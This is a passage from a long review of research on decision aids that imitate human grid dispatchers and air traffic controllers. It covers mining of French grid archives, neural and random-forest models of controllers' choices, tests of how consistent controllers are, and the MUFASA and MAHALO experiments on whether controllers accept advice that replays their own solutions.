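The probabilities also provide a ranked list of suggestions. Donnot and colleagues propose searching the few substations that rank highest. Searching more substations takes more computing time but is more likely to find a remedy.

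A model can accurately predict records held back from its training and still do badly in use, because the records contain only situations that operators' own decisions led to. If an operator accepts a suggestion that no operator would have made, the grid may enter a configuration that is not in the records, and the model's next suggestion is then more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model departs from practice in 5 per cent of decisions. The chance of at least one departure in ten successive decisions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and after the first departure the error rate may rise above 5 per cent.

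de Jong and colleagues, who trained a network to copy two rule-based programs, name this problem distribution shift. Their network kept a small simulated grid running on 96.3 per cent of days when all lines were in service. When lines failed at random, which never happened in its training data, the figure was 86.3 per cent. Distribution shift can explain only part of the drop, because the better of the two programs also fell, from 100 to 92.4 per cent.

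One suggested remedy is a method called DAgger. The model acts, the expert indicates what he or she would have done in the resulting situations, and these answers are added to the training data. This takes only computing time when the expert is a program, but dispatchers would have to spend hours in a simulator solving problems they would not have got into themselves.

An operator who rejects the occasional bad suggestion keeps the system in familiar situations, which limits the damage. But regular use of an aid changes the records it learns from. Donnot and colleagues suggest retraining their models periodically, for example at weekends. By then the archive would include actions that dispatchers took because the aid suggested them, and the retrained model would learn from these as further examples of what dispatchers do.

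### Finding remedies in the French archive

RTE saves the state of the French high-voltage grid every five minutes. Donnot and colleagues had about 485,000 of these snapshots, from November 2011 to August 2016, each recording generation, demand, voltages and topology. If a breaker opened between two snapshots, nothing in the data shows whether a dispatcher opened it to relieve a line, prepare for maintenance or test the breaker.

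The group inferred the reason by simulating what would have happened without the switching:

1. Take the grid at one time and again some time later.
2. Build an imaginary grid that combines the earlier topology with the later generation and demand. This is the grid that would have existed if nobody had switched anything.
3. Simulate the flows. If no line is overloaded, discard the case.
4. If a line is overloaded, apply the changes that dispatchers really made in the interval, in the smallest possible sets, and keep any set that removes the overload.

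Suppose dispatchers rearranged three substations between five and six in the evening, while demand was rising. With the five o'clock topology, the six o'clock demand would load one line to 104 per cent of its limit. Making only the first substation's change lowers this to 91 per cent, and neither of the other changes has any effect. The algorithm keeps the first change as a remedy for that overload and drops the other two.

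The group ran the method on the first six months of 2012.

| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Imaginary grids simulated | 1,163,940 |
| Unsafe grids, with at least one overloaded line | 81,476 |
| Unsafe grids that a single action fixed | 17,587 |
| Distinct remedial actions | 3,266 |
| Lines overloaded at least once | 2,008 |
| Overloaded lines with at least one remedy | 964 |

To keep the computation manageable, the group compared snapshots at 26 fixed intervals, from five minutes to 24 hours. They tested changes at one substation at a time, because operators told them that security rarely requires changing more than one at once. They counted a line as overloaded if it exceeded 95 per cent of its limit with every component in service, because applying the N-1 criterion would have taken about 10,000 times as much computation.

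Leaving out the N-1 criterion is a serious limitation. Dispatchers often act to prevent an overload that would occur only if something else failed first. The search cannot identify such actions as remedies, so the data omit much of the practice they are supposed to capture. The group hoped to repeat the search under the full criterion once a neural network could replace the slow simulator.

In almost four-fifths of the unsafe grids, no single action would have made the grid safe. Some of these grids may have needed changes at several substations together. In other cases, dispatchers may have let a line run above 95 per cent.

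The figure of 17,587 also overstates the number of decisions. With snapshots every five minutes and an interval of one hour, twelve pairs of snapshots span the same switching operation, and each pair can produce its own unsafe grid. Longer intervals add many more pairs. The 3,266 distinct actions better show how varied the decisions were, although a switching operation counts twice if it relieves two different lines.

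Dispatchers also may not have taken these actions to fix an overload. A maintenance operation that happened to unload a line would pass the same test. Donnot and colleagues write only that the actions "could have been done for solving a security issue". The algorithm checks that the original overload is gone, but leaves it to the simulator to check whether the change causes another.

The imitation model, which the group left to later work, would copy less of what dispatchers do than the group's case for acceptance implies. It would predict only the substation where a remedy is likely, and a program would then list and test every possible configuration of that substation. The dispatcher might recognise the location but be shown a configuration that nobody at RTE had used. The paper also mentions ranking a dictionary of about 3,000 past remedies, which would keep the advice closer to what dispatchers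 had done.

### Learning from controllers in simulators

*A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Guleria, Tran and colleagues, 2021) points out that recorded flight tracks contain no conflicts to learn from, because air traffic controllers have already resolved them. Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by giving people designed conflicts in a simulator and recording what they do. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviews 16 papers, notes that most approaches rely on artificial, isolated scenarios. Most of this research therefore shows that a model can learn from simulator exercises, which is easier than learning from the records of a working control room.

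A system can learn what operators do from images. *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 12 university staff and students. Their experience of air traffic control tasks varied, and none was a professional controller. Each completed four 20-minute runs with ten designed conflicts per run. Whenever a participant gave an aircraft a command, the simulator saved the command with an image of that aircraft's solution space diagram. This diagram plots every heading and speed the aircraft could take and shades those that would bring it too close to another aircraft, so a single image shows both the conflict and the possible ways out of it.

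The researchers used convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image to detect edges and corners, then combine these into larger shapes. For each participant, they trained separate networks to predict a command's type (a heading, a speed or a direct route to the exit point), direction and approximate size.

The researchers scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. Simple accuracy can mislead. If a participant gives heading commands 95 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts "heading" is 95 per cent accurate but has learned nothing about when the participant does something else. On the fourth run, which they had kept out of training, the average score was 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type.

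Some of the errors arose because the image shows only one moment, while participants sometimes planned several steps ahead, for example by turning an aircraft temporarily towards a distant conflict to get it past a near one. In a follow-up thesis, *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, the network was significantly more accurate and predicted exact headings and speeds instead of broad ranges.

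Guleria and colleagues recorded two controllers resolving 612 and 571 conflicts in a simulated sector near Singapore, then trained five models for each controller to predict the whole manoeuvre. The models predict, in order, which aircraft the controller will move, when, onto what heading, how far off its route, and where it will rejoin the route. Each prediction becomes an input to the next model, so if the first model picks the wrong aircraft, the later predictions are wrong too. All five models are random forests, which combine the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

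The two controllers worked differently. Controller A acted 6.6 minutes before the loss of separation, on average, and usually turned the aircraft farther from the crossing point behind the nearer one. Controller B acted earlier, at 8.7 minutes, and sent aircraft an average of 16 nautical miles off their route, compared with A's 11. The models chose the right aircraft in 95.1 per cent of cases for A and 93.7 per cent for B. They predicted where the manoeuvre began to within about half a nautical mile.

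These figures may be too favourable. The researchers tested the models on the same five crossing points they had used for training. Their list of inputs also includes the initial heading of the aircraft that the controller moved, and nobody can know which aircraft that is until the controller has chosen. If the model that predicts this choice received that input, it had a strong clue to the answer.

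Other researchers reward a program for following the controller's habits. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, which is usually given for safety or efficiency. Regtuit and colleagues (2018), in *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning*, based the reward partly on how closely the program followed the controller's strategy. According to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control*, they first grouped the recorded solutions with k-means clustering, which puts each solution in the group whose average it most resembles. This separated the controller's main strategies from occasional deviations. When a controller deliberately switched between three set strategies, the method found all three.

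Separating strategies avoids an error that averaging can cause. If a controller turns an aircraft 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half, a model that predicts the average turn will recommend flying straight on, into the conflict. However, the test by Regtuit and colleagues was simple. Guleria and colleagues note that it involved two aircraft meeting at one of three standard angles, and that the controller could move only one of them, chosen in advance.

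Many of these studies also exclude altitude changes. The 2025 survey cites two studies in which controllers preferred to resolve conflicts by changing altitude, so a model limited to headings and speeds may never learn what they would normally do. The survey also warns against using students in place of controllers. In one experiment, undergraduates with three hours of training made choices quite unlike those of professionals.

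### How far controllers repeat themselves

All these methods depend on people acting similarly in similar situations. Westin tested this by giving 30 controllers and trainees each conflict four times, rotated on the screen so that they would not recognise it. The 16 participants in Ireland solved four conflicts, each favouring a particular solution. The 14 in Sweden, nine of them trainees, solved one symmetrical conflict that did not favour either aircraft. Westin called participants consistent if they solved a conflict the same way at least three times out of four.

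Whether two solutions count as the same depends on how they are classified. Turning aircraft A behind B and turning B behind A both put the turned aircraft behind the other, but they leave different aircraft ahead. Westin therefore classified each solution in several ways. The table shows how many of the 16 participants in Ireland were consistent on each high-level choice.

| Choice | Conflict 1 | Conflict 2 | Conflict 3 | Conflict 4 |
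|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one aircraft or both | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Pass in front or behind | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Which aircraft ends up ahead | 15 | 7 | 13 | 16 |

Westin concluded that controllers repeat high-level choices, such as whether to pass in front or behind, but not details such as the direction or angle of a turn. When he classified solutions to the second conflict by number of aircraft, choice of aircraft, type of command and direction, only one participant in 16 was consistent on all four.

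Three times out of four is a low bar, though. Someone who tossed a coin each time to decide between front and behind would reach it with probability

$$\frac{1+4+4+1}{16} = 62.5\%,$$

where the numerator counts the sequences with zero, one, three or four heads. Among 16 people tossing coins, about ten would count as consistent. Over the four conflicts, coin tossing would produce 40 consistent results out of 64, and the controllers produced 43. The fall in consistency at finer levels is also partly a matter of arithmetic, since someone choosing at random among four options would pass only about 20 per cent of the time.

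Participants were much more consistent about which aircraft ended up ahead, with 51 consistent results out of 64. But the conflicts favoured one order, and most people chose it. In the first conflict, 92 per cent of all solutions put the same aircraft ahead. A group model could learn this shared preference without any information about individual style.

The best evidence for stable personal styles comes from the symmetrical conflict in Sweden. All five experienced controllers were consistent about passing in front or behind, with four preferring behind and one in front. If they had chosen by coin toss, all five would have counted as consistent only about 10 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive, but the group is very small. Six of the nine trainees were consistent, about as many as chance would produce. The 2025 survey reports that a later study of eight controllers also linked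 experience with consistency, so working operators may be easier to copy than the novices in many experiments.

Westin's participants may have varied more than they would at work because the solution space diagram showed them all the available solutions, which may have encouraged them to try unfamiliar ones.

### The ceiling on matching

An operator's inconsistency limits how well any model can match their choices. If an operator chooses A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time in situations that look identical in the records, an aid can match at most 70 per cent of those choices, which it does by always suggesting A.

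Replaying one of the operator's own past decisions, chosen at random, does worse. Both the past and the present decision are A with probability 0.7 × 0.7, and both are B with probability 0.3 × 0.3, so they match with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58.$$

The operator's usual choice therefore predicts the next decision better than any one past decision does. Similar smoothing helps explain how a model of a judge can outperform the judge. The table gives the same calculation for other splits, and the chance that an operator with each split would count as consistent in Westin's test.

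| How often the operator chooses A and B | Best possible match | Match with a random past decision | Chance of counting as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 82% | 95% |
| 70% and 30% | 70% | 58% | 74% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 63% |

An operator who splits 70 to 30 between A and B will therefore usually pass Westin's test, but an aid that makes one suggestion will still differ from the operator's choice three times in ten. A ranked list that includes both A and B will always contain the operator's choice, but the operator must still decide between them.

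In a study of 12 participants by van Rooijen and colleagues, prediction scores were higher for more consistent participants (correlation 0.75). They measured consistency mostly by how often a participant used his or her favourite type and direction of command, whatever the situation. This measure can therefore make people who sensibly adapt to each conflict look inconsistent.

An operator's inconsistency limits a model's accuracy only when the model's inputs cannot explain it. Controller A in the Singapore study moved the farther aircraft in 432 of 612 conflicts, or 71 per cent. If the exceptions had been random, no model could have predicted which aircraft A would move more than 71 per cent of the time. But A mostly made exceptions when it was hard to tell which aircraft was farther away. The model's accuracy of 95.1 per cent may be somewhat inflated, but it still suggests that other inputs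 helped to predict A's choices.

Missing information can make a consistent expert look erratic. De Jong and colleagues trained a network to copy programs that follow fixed rules and so always respond to the same information in the same way. After training on 196,477 examples, the network predicted only 76.4 per cent of the programs' actions on new data. The programs used forecasts of generation and demand that the network did not receive, which the researchers suspect was part of the problem. Without the forecasts, two situations could give the network almost identical inputs but call for different actions. In a sample of 2,500 examples, the network was right 93 per cent of the time when the most similar example had the same action, and 44 per cent when it did not. It also didn't predict rare actions often enough.

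Dispatchers have many sources of information that a grid archive leaves out. A model can learn that a dispatcher has avoided a faulty breaker for years, but if the dispatcher avoids a breaker for one afternoon because a maintenance crew phoned to say it was out of use, the choice looks inconsistent in the archive. Recording more of what operators know when they decide could therefore raise the limit on how accurately a model can predict their decisions, even if operators do not change how they work.

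A wrong prediction can still be good advice. The network failed to predict almost a quarter of the programs' actions, yet it managed 96.3 per cent of days on the intact grid. The figure rose to about 99 per cent when a simulator first checked each action and replaced risky ones with no action. A different remedy may keep the grid running just as well, but if operators accept advice because they recognise it, a good remedy that they would not have chosen lacks that advantage.

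### Personal and group models

Whether a personal model or a group model predicts better depends on why operators' decisions vary. Suppose half the controllers in a group always pass in front and the other half always pass behind. Personal models can match every decision, but a group model that cannot tell the controllers apart can match only half. If every controller instead passes in front 70 per cent of the time, both kinds of model can match at most 70 per cent of decisions.

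Van Rooijen and colleagues' participants fell in between. Personal models scored 0.08 higher than general ones on average, a statistically significant difference. The gain was 0.20 for one participant, whose personal model scored 0.72 on that person's decisions and 0.37 on other people's. For two others, the personal model did no better than the general one or did worse, perhaps because those participants changed strategy in the final run.

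This comparison favoured personal models in one respect, because the researchers trained each general model on only as many examples as a personal model received. That is a fair way to test whether people have different styles, but a group model in real use could train on all the data from the 12 participants, which might close the 0.08 gap.

Personal models need a lot of data from each person. Guleria and colleagues used more than 570 conflicts per controller, and their models covered only sideways manoeuvres. In their experiment, van Rooijen and colleagues presented 40 conflicts in 80 minutes. At that pace, one controller would need 19 hours to work through 570. Covering changes of altitude and speed as well would take longer, and controllers may change their methods as they gain experience. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* suggests first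 training a model on a group and then adjusting it with a smaller amount of data from each individual, but warns that a group model may mix conflicting strategies.

For grid dispatchers, a group model is probably the only practical choice at first. The snapshots that Donnot and colleagues describe contain the grid's state but not the name of the dispatcher on duty. Even with names, the 3,266 distinct actions from half a year would include few examples of any one dispatcher handling any one problem.

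### Writing the practice down

Some recent systems do not need large records because they follow controllers' methods through rules that people write. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes part of an assistant for air traffic controllers that the European research project AWARE is developing. This part resolves conflicts by working through a hierarchy of decisions meant to resemble an expert controller's reasoning, and its developers built it without machine learning. It checks that each manoeuvre would still work after delays of 15 and 30 seconds, to allow for the time a controller takes to respond.

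*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) also uses rules, in an agent called Mallard, because they are easier to inspect than the output of reinforcement learning. Aircraft under Mallard's control follow predefined routes, so the agent makes discrete choices, such as which lane an aircraft should take, instead of choosing from all possible headings. This design would also suit an aid that imitates controllers, because the aid would not need to learn exact turn angles, which Westin's participants did not repeat.

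The quality of such rules depends on how well developers understand what controllers do, and controllers' own descriptions can be misleading. Westin showed the participants in Sweden a still picture of the symmetrical conflict they had met in the simulator and asked how they would solve it. Four of the 14 said they would turn aircraft QS behind aircraft OM. Nobody proposed turning OM behind QS, although in the simulator that had been the most common solution that moved only one aircraft.

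## Whether operators accept their own past solutions

Researchers on the European project MUFASA tested the second premise, that operators accept advice more readily when it matches their own practice. They used recordings of what controllers did, so they didn't have to rely on controllers' accounts of their methods or on a model to predict them. They had 16 controllers solve conflicts by hand, and weeks later offered them recorded solutions, their own and their colleagues', as machine advice. Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. This supports the premise, but two small follow-up studies barely reproduced the difference, and part of it may reflect which solutions were popular with everyone.

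### Replaying solutions as machine advice

The MUFASA project (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) started in 2011 as part of the research around SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. According to Leonardo Times, an aerospace magazine from Delft, the project's partners were Lockheed Martin UK, the Delft university, the Center for Human Performance Research and the Irish Aviation Authority. They wanted to know whether controllers would take advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. Nobody could build such a machine, and earlier aids such as the Controller Resolution Assistant could not guarantee a match with any one controller because they copied strategies common to many. Replaying a controller's own past solutions could guarantee that match.

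Westin, who worked on the project, took the idea from an experiment by Fuld and colleagues. Operators in that experiment watched disguised replays of their own work and blamed the automation more readily than themselves for errors they had made.

Replays also keep an algorithm's faults out of the comparison. Controllers might reject a real algorithm's advice because it wasted fuel or created a new conflict, and researchers could mistake this for a dislike of unfamiliar methods. In MUFASA, both kinds of advice solved the conflict and came from controllers at the same centre, Shannon in Ireland. A left turn that was one controller's own solution could be shown to another as unfamiliar advice.

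The experiment took four weeks:

1. In the first week, each controller handled 16 two-minute scenarios without advice, and the simulator recorded the solutions.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers coded each solution by aircraft, type of command and direction. They then prepared eight of the controller's own solutions and eight from colleagues as advisories. A colleague's solution had to differ on at least one of these points.
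3. In the last week, the same controllers handled the same traffic with an "automation advisory". The simulator beeped and drew a new heading, speed or both on the solution space diagram. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept the advisory, which carried it out at once, or reject it and find their own solution.

The 16 scenarios came from four traffic patterns, each with one planned conflict. The researchers made four versions of each pattern by rotating the map and renaming the points where aircraft entered and left. Rotation preserves every distance, angle and speed, so the same solution still works, but the display looks new. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

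This 2×2×2 design varied three factors, each with two settings. The advisory was either the controller's own past solution or a colleague's. Traffic was either complex, with 8 to 14 aircraft in the sector, or simple, with 3 to 8. The third factor was the aid's authority over unanswered advisories, which lapsed under "management by consent" but were carried out by the aid under "management by exception". *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) cites studies from several fields in which acceptance fell as the automation gained authority. At Shannon, however, controllers seldom let the 15 seconds run out, so the two authority settings looked almost identical to them. The team found no difference between these settings and merged them.

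### What the Shannon controllers did

Controllers accepted 337 of 512 advisories, or 65.8 per cent. The total of 512 fits if each of the 16 controllers went through the set of 16 advisories twice, once under each level of authority.

| Measure | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, complex traffic | +0.32 | −0.01 |
| Agreement, simple traffic | +0.15 | −0.46 |
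| Response time, all advisories | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |
| Response time, complex traffic | 4.5 s | 5.8 s |
| Response time, simple traffic | 5.4 s | 6.1 s |

After each scenario, controllers rated their agreement with the advisory from 1 to 100. The table gives these ratings in standard deviations from the average, so zero is an average rating. Controllers agreed more with their own solutions in both kinds of traffic. The overall difference in agreement was statistically significant, as were the differences in acceptance (*p* = 0.005) and response time.

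Traffic complexity affected acceptance almost as much as whose solution was offered. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in complex traffic and 57.0 per cent in simple traffic. Westin suggests that busy controllers may have accepted advice without evaluating it fully, or that controllers with time to spare may have tried out alternatives. The complex and simple scenarios also contained different conflicts, which may explain some of the gap. Controllers still favoured their own solutions in complex traffic, by a slightly wider margin than in simple traffic, so they were not accepting everything blindly.

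Controllers spent an extra second on colleagues' solutions partly because they rejected more of them, and rejecting took longer than accepting. If they had accepted colleagues' solutions as often as their own, their average response time for colleagues' solutions would have been about 0.75 × 5.0 + 0.25 × 7.2 = 5.6 seconds. The extra rejections therefore explain only about a third of the gap.

### A personal preference or a shared one

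Even with replay, the comparison has a weakness, because the colleague's solution always had to differ from the controller's own. When most controllers solve a conflict the same way, most of them therefore see the popular solution when shown their own and a rarer one when shown their colleague's.

Suppose that 12 of the 16 controllers turn aircraft A and four turn aircraft B. Suppose also that they all accept 80 per cent of advice to turn A and 50 per cent of advice to turn B, whichever aircraft they had turned themselves.

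| Source of the advisory | Controllers advised to turn A | Controllers advised to turn B | Expected acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solution | 12 | 4 | 72.5% |
| Colleague's solution | 4 | 12 | 57.5% |

The gap is 15 points, even though nobody in the example prefers their own solution. At Shannon, controllers favoured particular solutions in all four conflicts, and in one conflict nearly all of them put the same aircraft ahead. The distortion there may be much smaller than in the example, because a colleague's solution could keep the popular aircraft order and differ only in the command. Comparing how often controllers accepted common and rare solutions would show how large the distortion was.

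The answer affects the choice between personal and group models. A group model would provide most of the benefit if controllers were mainly accepting popular solutions, but less if they were accepting their own. If a group model's suggestions matched the controller's own solution half the time and otherwise resembled a colleague's, controllers would accept about 66 per cent of them, halfway between the two figures from Shannon.

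The result is a problem for Donnot and colleagues' argument in either case, because they expect dispatchers to accept actions that dispatchers have already taken. Every advisory at Shannon repeated what a controller at the same centre had already done, yet controllers rejected more than four in ten of their colleagues' solutions.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Westin reports that controllers rejected 64 of 256 of their own solutions from a few weeks before, or 25 per cent. The project page for the follow-up, TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, gives the number as 61, or 23.8 per cent.

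This is less odd than it sounds, because controllers do not always solve the same conflict in the same way. Let *p* be the chance that a controller would choose the recorded solution again, and *m* the rate at which controllers accept advice that matches their present choice. If they accept the other replays as often as they accept colleagues' solutions, then

$$0.750 = p\,m + (1-p) \times 0.566.$$

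A controller who splits 70 to 30 between two options repeats a random past decision 58 per cent of the time. With *p* = 0.58, the equation gives *m* = 0.88, so on these assumptions controllers would accept 88 per cent of advisories that matched their present choice, and the Shannon figures would understate the effect of a true match. But controllers using a working aid would be just as inconsistent, so its designers should expect acceptance closer to the Shannon figures.

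The "own" solutions were also not always exact copies. Some controllers solved conflicts by turning both aircraft, but the simulator could display advice for only one, so the researchers used the first command. A controller who had planned two gentle turns might reasonably reject one of them offered alone. The researchers also counted an advisory as the controller's own if it moved the same aircraft in the same direction, even if by a noticeably different amount, such as 20 degrees.

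Controllers had also seen how their first solutions turned out, because each scenario continued after they resolved the conflict. Some may have learned from a poor solution and rejected it when they saw it again.

None of these explanations depends on controllers disliking machines. But the team also suspected that controllers might be biased against automated advice or might not have understood the advisories, and ran a small study of each possibility.

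### The same advice with a human label

If controllers reject their own solutions because they distrust automation, they should accept them more readily when the solutions appear to come from a person. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* with five Swedish controllers who had an average of 8.7 years' experience. The researchers told them before one set of runs that an air traffic controller had made the advisories, and before the other set that automation had generated them. A label in the advisory window repeated the claim. Under each label, every controller received one of their own solutions and one from a colleague.

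The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. The one they rejected was a controller's own solution, labelled as coming from automation. Because they accepted almost every advisory, the study could not show whether the label or the match to a controller's own solution made any difference. Two of the five controllers said they had accepted advisories they did not agree with, and one participant "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions.

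The controllers' opinions did shift a little with the label. For each question, they marked a point on a line between "human" and "automation" to show which source they favoured. On average, they leaned 6.6 per cent towards the human when asked which source was safer, and 19 per cent when asked whose solutions were more like their own, although both labels were attached to identical solutions. A label may therefore affect how familiar advice seems. But two of the five controllers gave neutral answers throughout, and a standard trust questionnaire showed no clear difference between the sources.

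Lay people in the experiments by Logg and colleagues gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. These five controllers showed no such preference, which suggests that designers of an imitative aid would gain little by hiding its human origin. The sample is too small to show whether emphasizing that origin would help.

### A clearer display for trainees

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, distinguish two reasons why controllers reject advice. Either they cannot tell what the automation is doing and why, or they understand it but would solve the problem differently. In their second follow-up, the researchers tried to separate the two by changing the display. Nine Swedish trainees, each with about a year of on-the-job training left, worked with two versions of the solution space diagram. The simpler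 version showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed. The fuller version also showed every available speed, and the shape of each unsafe zone indicated where the other aircraft was coming from.

Westin predicted that a solution's resemblance to the trainee's own method would matter only on the simpler display. The fuller display would let trainees see why a colleague's solution worked, so they would have less need for it to be familiar.

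The trainees accepted 26 of 36 advisories (72.2 per cent), and the rate was the same on each display. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories based on their own solutions (77.8 per cent) and 12 of 18 based on their colleagues' (66.7 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.896). Westin and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a replication of the Shannon result, which overstates the evidence. The study could not have refuted that result either, because with 18 advisories of each kind, even a true gap of 18 percentage points would usually fail to reach significance.

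Across the two follow-ups, operators accepted their own solutions in 23 of 28 cases and colleagues' solutions in 22 of 28. Both studies used a symmetrical conflict that favoured neither aircraft, so they largely avoid the problem of popular solutions. The small difference could mean that popularity produced much of the gap at Shannon, but the samples are too small to rule out a personal preference as large as that gap.

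Trainees said that the fuller display was more cluttered but helped them understand why the aid suggested a solution. They did not accept more advice when using it. The display showed which headings and speeds were safe, but not why the aid preferred one of them, so the study was a weak test of whether explanations raise acceptance.

The fuller display also seems to have changed the trainees' own method. They had recorded their solutions on the simpler display, which does not show speed options at a glance. On the fuller one, they tended to use speed options more and to agree more with their colleagues' solutions than with their own, though neither difference was significant. Westin concludes that a solution may match a controller's method on one display but not on another. A company that gives its controllers or dispatchers new screens might therefore find that its records of how they work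 are out of date.

### Three explanations for the advantage

If controllers do favour their own solutions, there are at least three possible reasons, and only one requires designers to copy operators.

Controllers may accept a familiar solution simply because it lets them keep a plan that works. An optimiser would have this advantage only when it happened to recommend what the controller already intended.

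This is probably not the whole explanation, because the advisories came early. In the study of labels, the aid gave its advice 20 seconds into each scenario. When working by hand, the same controllers had first acted on the conflict after 53 seconds on average, and never before 32 seconds. The researchers chose the earlier time so that controllers would judge the advice before solving the conflict themselves. Some may already have decided what to do, but many probably had no plan to abandon. This might also be why the follow-ups found so little difference.

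A second possibility, which Westin favours, is that controllers can more easily work out the reasoning behind a solution they might have chosen. If so, explaining an optimiser's solutions well could lead controllers to accept them as readily as solutions that resemble their own.

Only the trainee study tested this idea, and the result was negative. A display that trainees found easier to understand did not reduce the advantage of their own solutions. But that advantage was only two advisories to begin with, and none of the studies measured whether controllers understood a particular advisory. Westin recommends that future experiments do so.

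The third explanation is that familiar advice is cheaper to check, an advantage that good checking tools could also give an optimiser.

The response times at Shannon fit this explanation best. Controllers answered faster when the solution was their own, by 1.3 seconds in complex traffic and 0.7 seconds in simple traffic. One would expect a larger gap in complex traffic if checking mattered most when time was short, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. The rejections are stronger evidence. Controllers rejected their own solutions in 6.0 seconds and a colleague's in 7.2. A rejected solution was presumably not part of the controller's present plan, so the first explanation gives no reason for this difference. If familiarity makes checking quicker, it should do so whether the controller accepts or rejects the solution.

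Westin found these times puzzling because he had expected controllers to dismiss the most unfamiliar solutions fastest. He suggests that controllers remembered some of their own earlier solutions as poor, and so could have rejected them quickly even if their own solutions were no easier to check.

The trainees' response times do not support the third explanation. Trainees took a median of 10.2 seconds to respond to colleagues' solutions on the simpler display and 13.3 seconds on the fuller one, yet they accepted the same share of advice on both. If the effort of checking strongly affected acceptance, they should have accepted less advice on the fuller display.

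In a better experiment, researchers would ask controllers for their plan just before the advisory appeared, record which aircraft they then inspected, and ask them why the aid had made its suggestion. If the first explanation is right, only advice that matches the stated plan should have an advantage. If the second is right, the advantage should vary with how well controllers explain the advice, and if the third is right, with how much they inspect before responding.

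### From the simulator to a working aid

The Shannon experiment was careful but artificial. Aircraft flew at a single level without wind, scenarios ran at four times normal speed, and controllers sent commands with a mouse instead of speaking to pilots. They also used a solution space diagram that was new to them, and some said they felt "driven" by it and assessed conflicts less thoroughly when busy. Sixteen controllers from one centre is a respectable sample for this kind of research, but they averaged only two and a half years of experience, and three were still finishing their training.

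The instructions may also have affected acceptance. The researchers told controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. This probably made controllers less worried about safety but also freer to reject advice. The instructions applied equally to both kinds of advisory, so they are more likely to have shifted overall acceptance rates than to have created the gap between the two kinds.

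The deception limits the findings in another way. Controllers thought an ordinary machine had generated the advice, but users of a real imitative aid would know, or soon learn, that it was based on recordings of their work. That might make them trust it more, but they might also object to being recorded or see little point in an aid that repeated what they already knew. Westin proposes repeating the experiment with controllers who know that the advice follows their own methods.

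The study also covers only first encounters with an aid. Westin and colleagues suggest using resemblance temporarily, so that a new aid would first recommend what the operator would have done, then gradually introduce better solutions as trust grew. The same approach could make workable the second stage that Donnot and colleagues planned, in which their model would improve on dispatchers' past actions. It assumes that operators who came to trust an aid because it agreed with them will still trust it when it begins to disagree. The MUFASA studies could not test this assumption because no participant used the aid for long enough.

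Most importantly for the case against optimisers, no controller in these studies received advice from one. *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, 2015) compared two human solutions. Controllers might find an optimiser's advice stranger than a colleague's and accept less than 56.6 per cent of it. They might also prefer it to their own solutions if it saved enough distance or later monitoring. Researchers compared optimisers' advice with controllers' own solutions only in the later MAHALO trials.

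## Copied advice compared with optimised and explained advice

The third premise for copying operators is that they accept advice less readily from an optimiser whose reasoning they cannot see. The MAHALO trials in Italy and Sweden tested this by offering controllers copied and optimised solutions to the same conflicts. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one scenario and least in another, and explanations did not reliably raise agreement with either kind of advice. Controllers seem to object to advice that differs from how they work, which optimised advice does not always do.

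### Three sources of advice for the same conflicts

MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation) was a European project that built on MUFASA and involved some of the same researchers. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes its trials with 34 controllers. Data from two controllers were faulty, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italians averaged 21.3 years of experience and the Swedes 16.5, compared with two and a half years for the controllers at Shannon.

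Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six scenarios six times each. Every conflict involved two aircraft at the same altitude on course to collide. Four to six weeks later, the controllers received advice on two of the six scenarios. The aircraft's paths crossed at 68 degrees in scenario A and at 134 degrees, closer to head-on, in scenario B.

The advice came from three sources:

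- Personal advice followed the individual controller's own solutions. The researchers had too little data to train a stable neural network for each person, so they looked for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions and built the personal models by hand.
- Group advice came from a neural network like the one van Rooijen and colleagues had used. The researchers trained it on 720 solutions for the Italian trial and on 1,296 solutions from both countries for the Swedish one.
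- Optimised advice made no use of controllers' solutions. It came from an existing algorithm in which other aircraft repel an aircraft and its destination attracts it. A reinforcement-learning program adjusted the algorithm's settings, mainly how far apart to keep the aircraft and how early to act, so that they stayed separated with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

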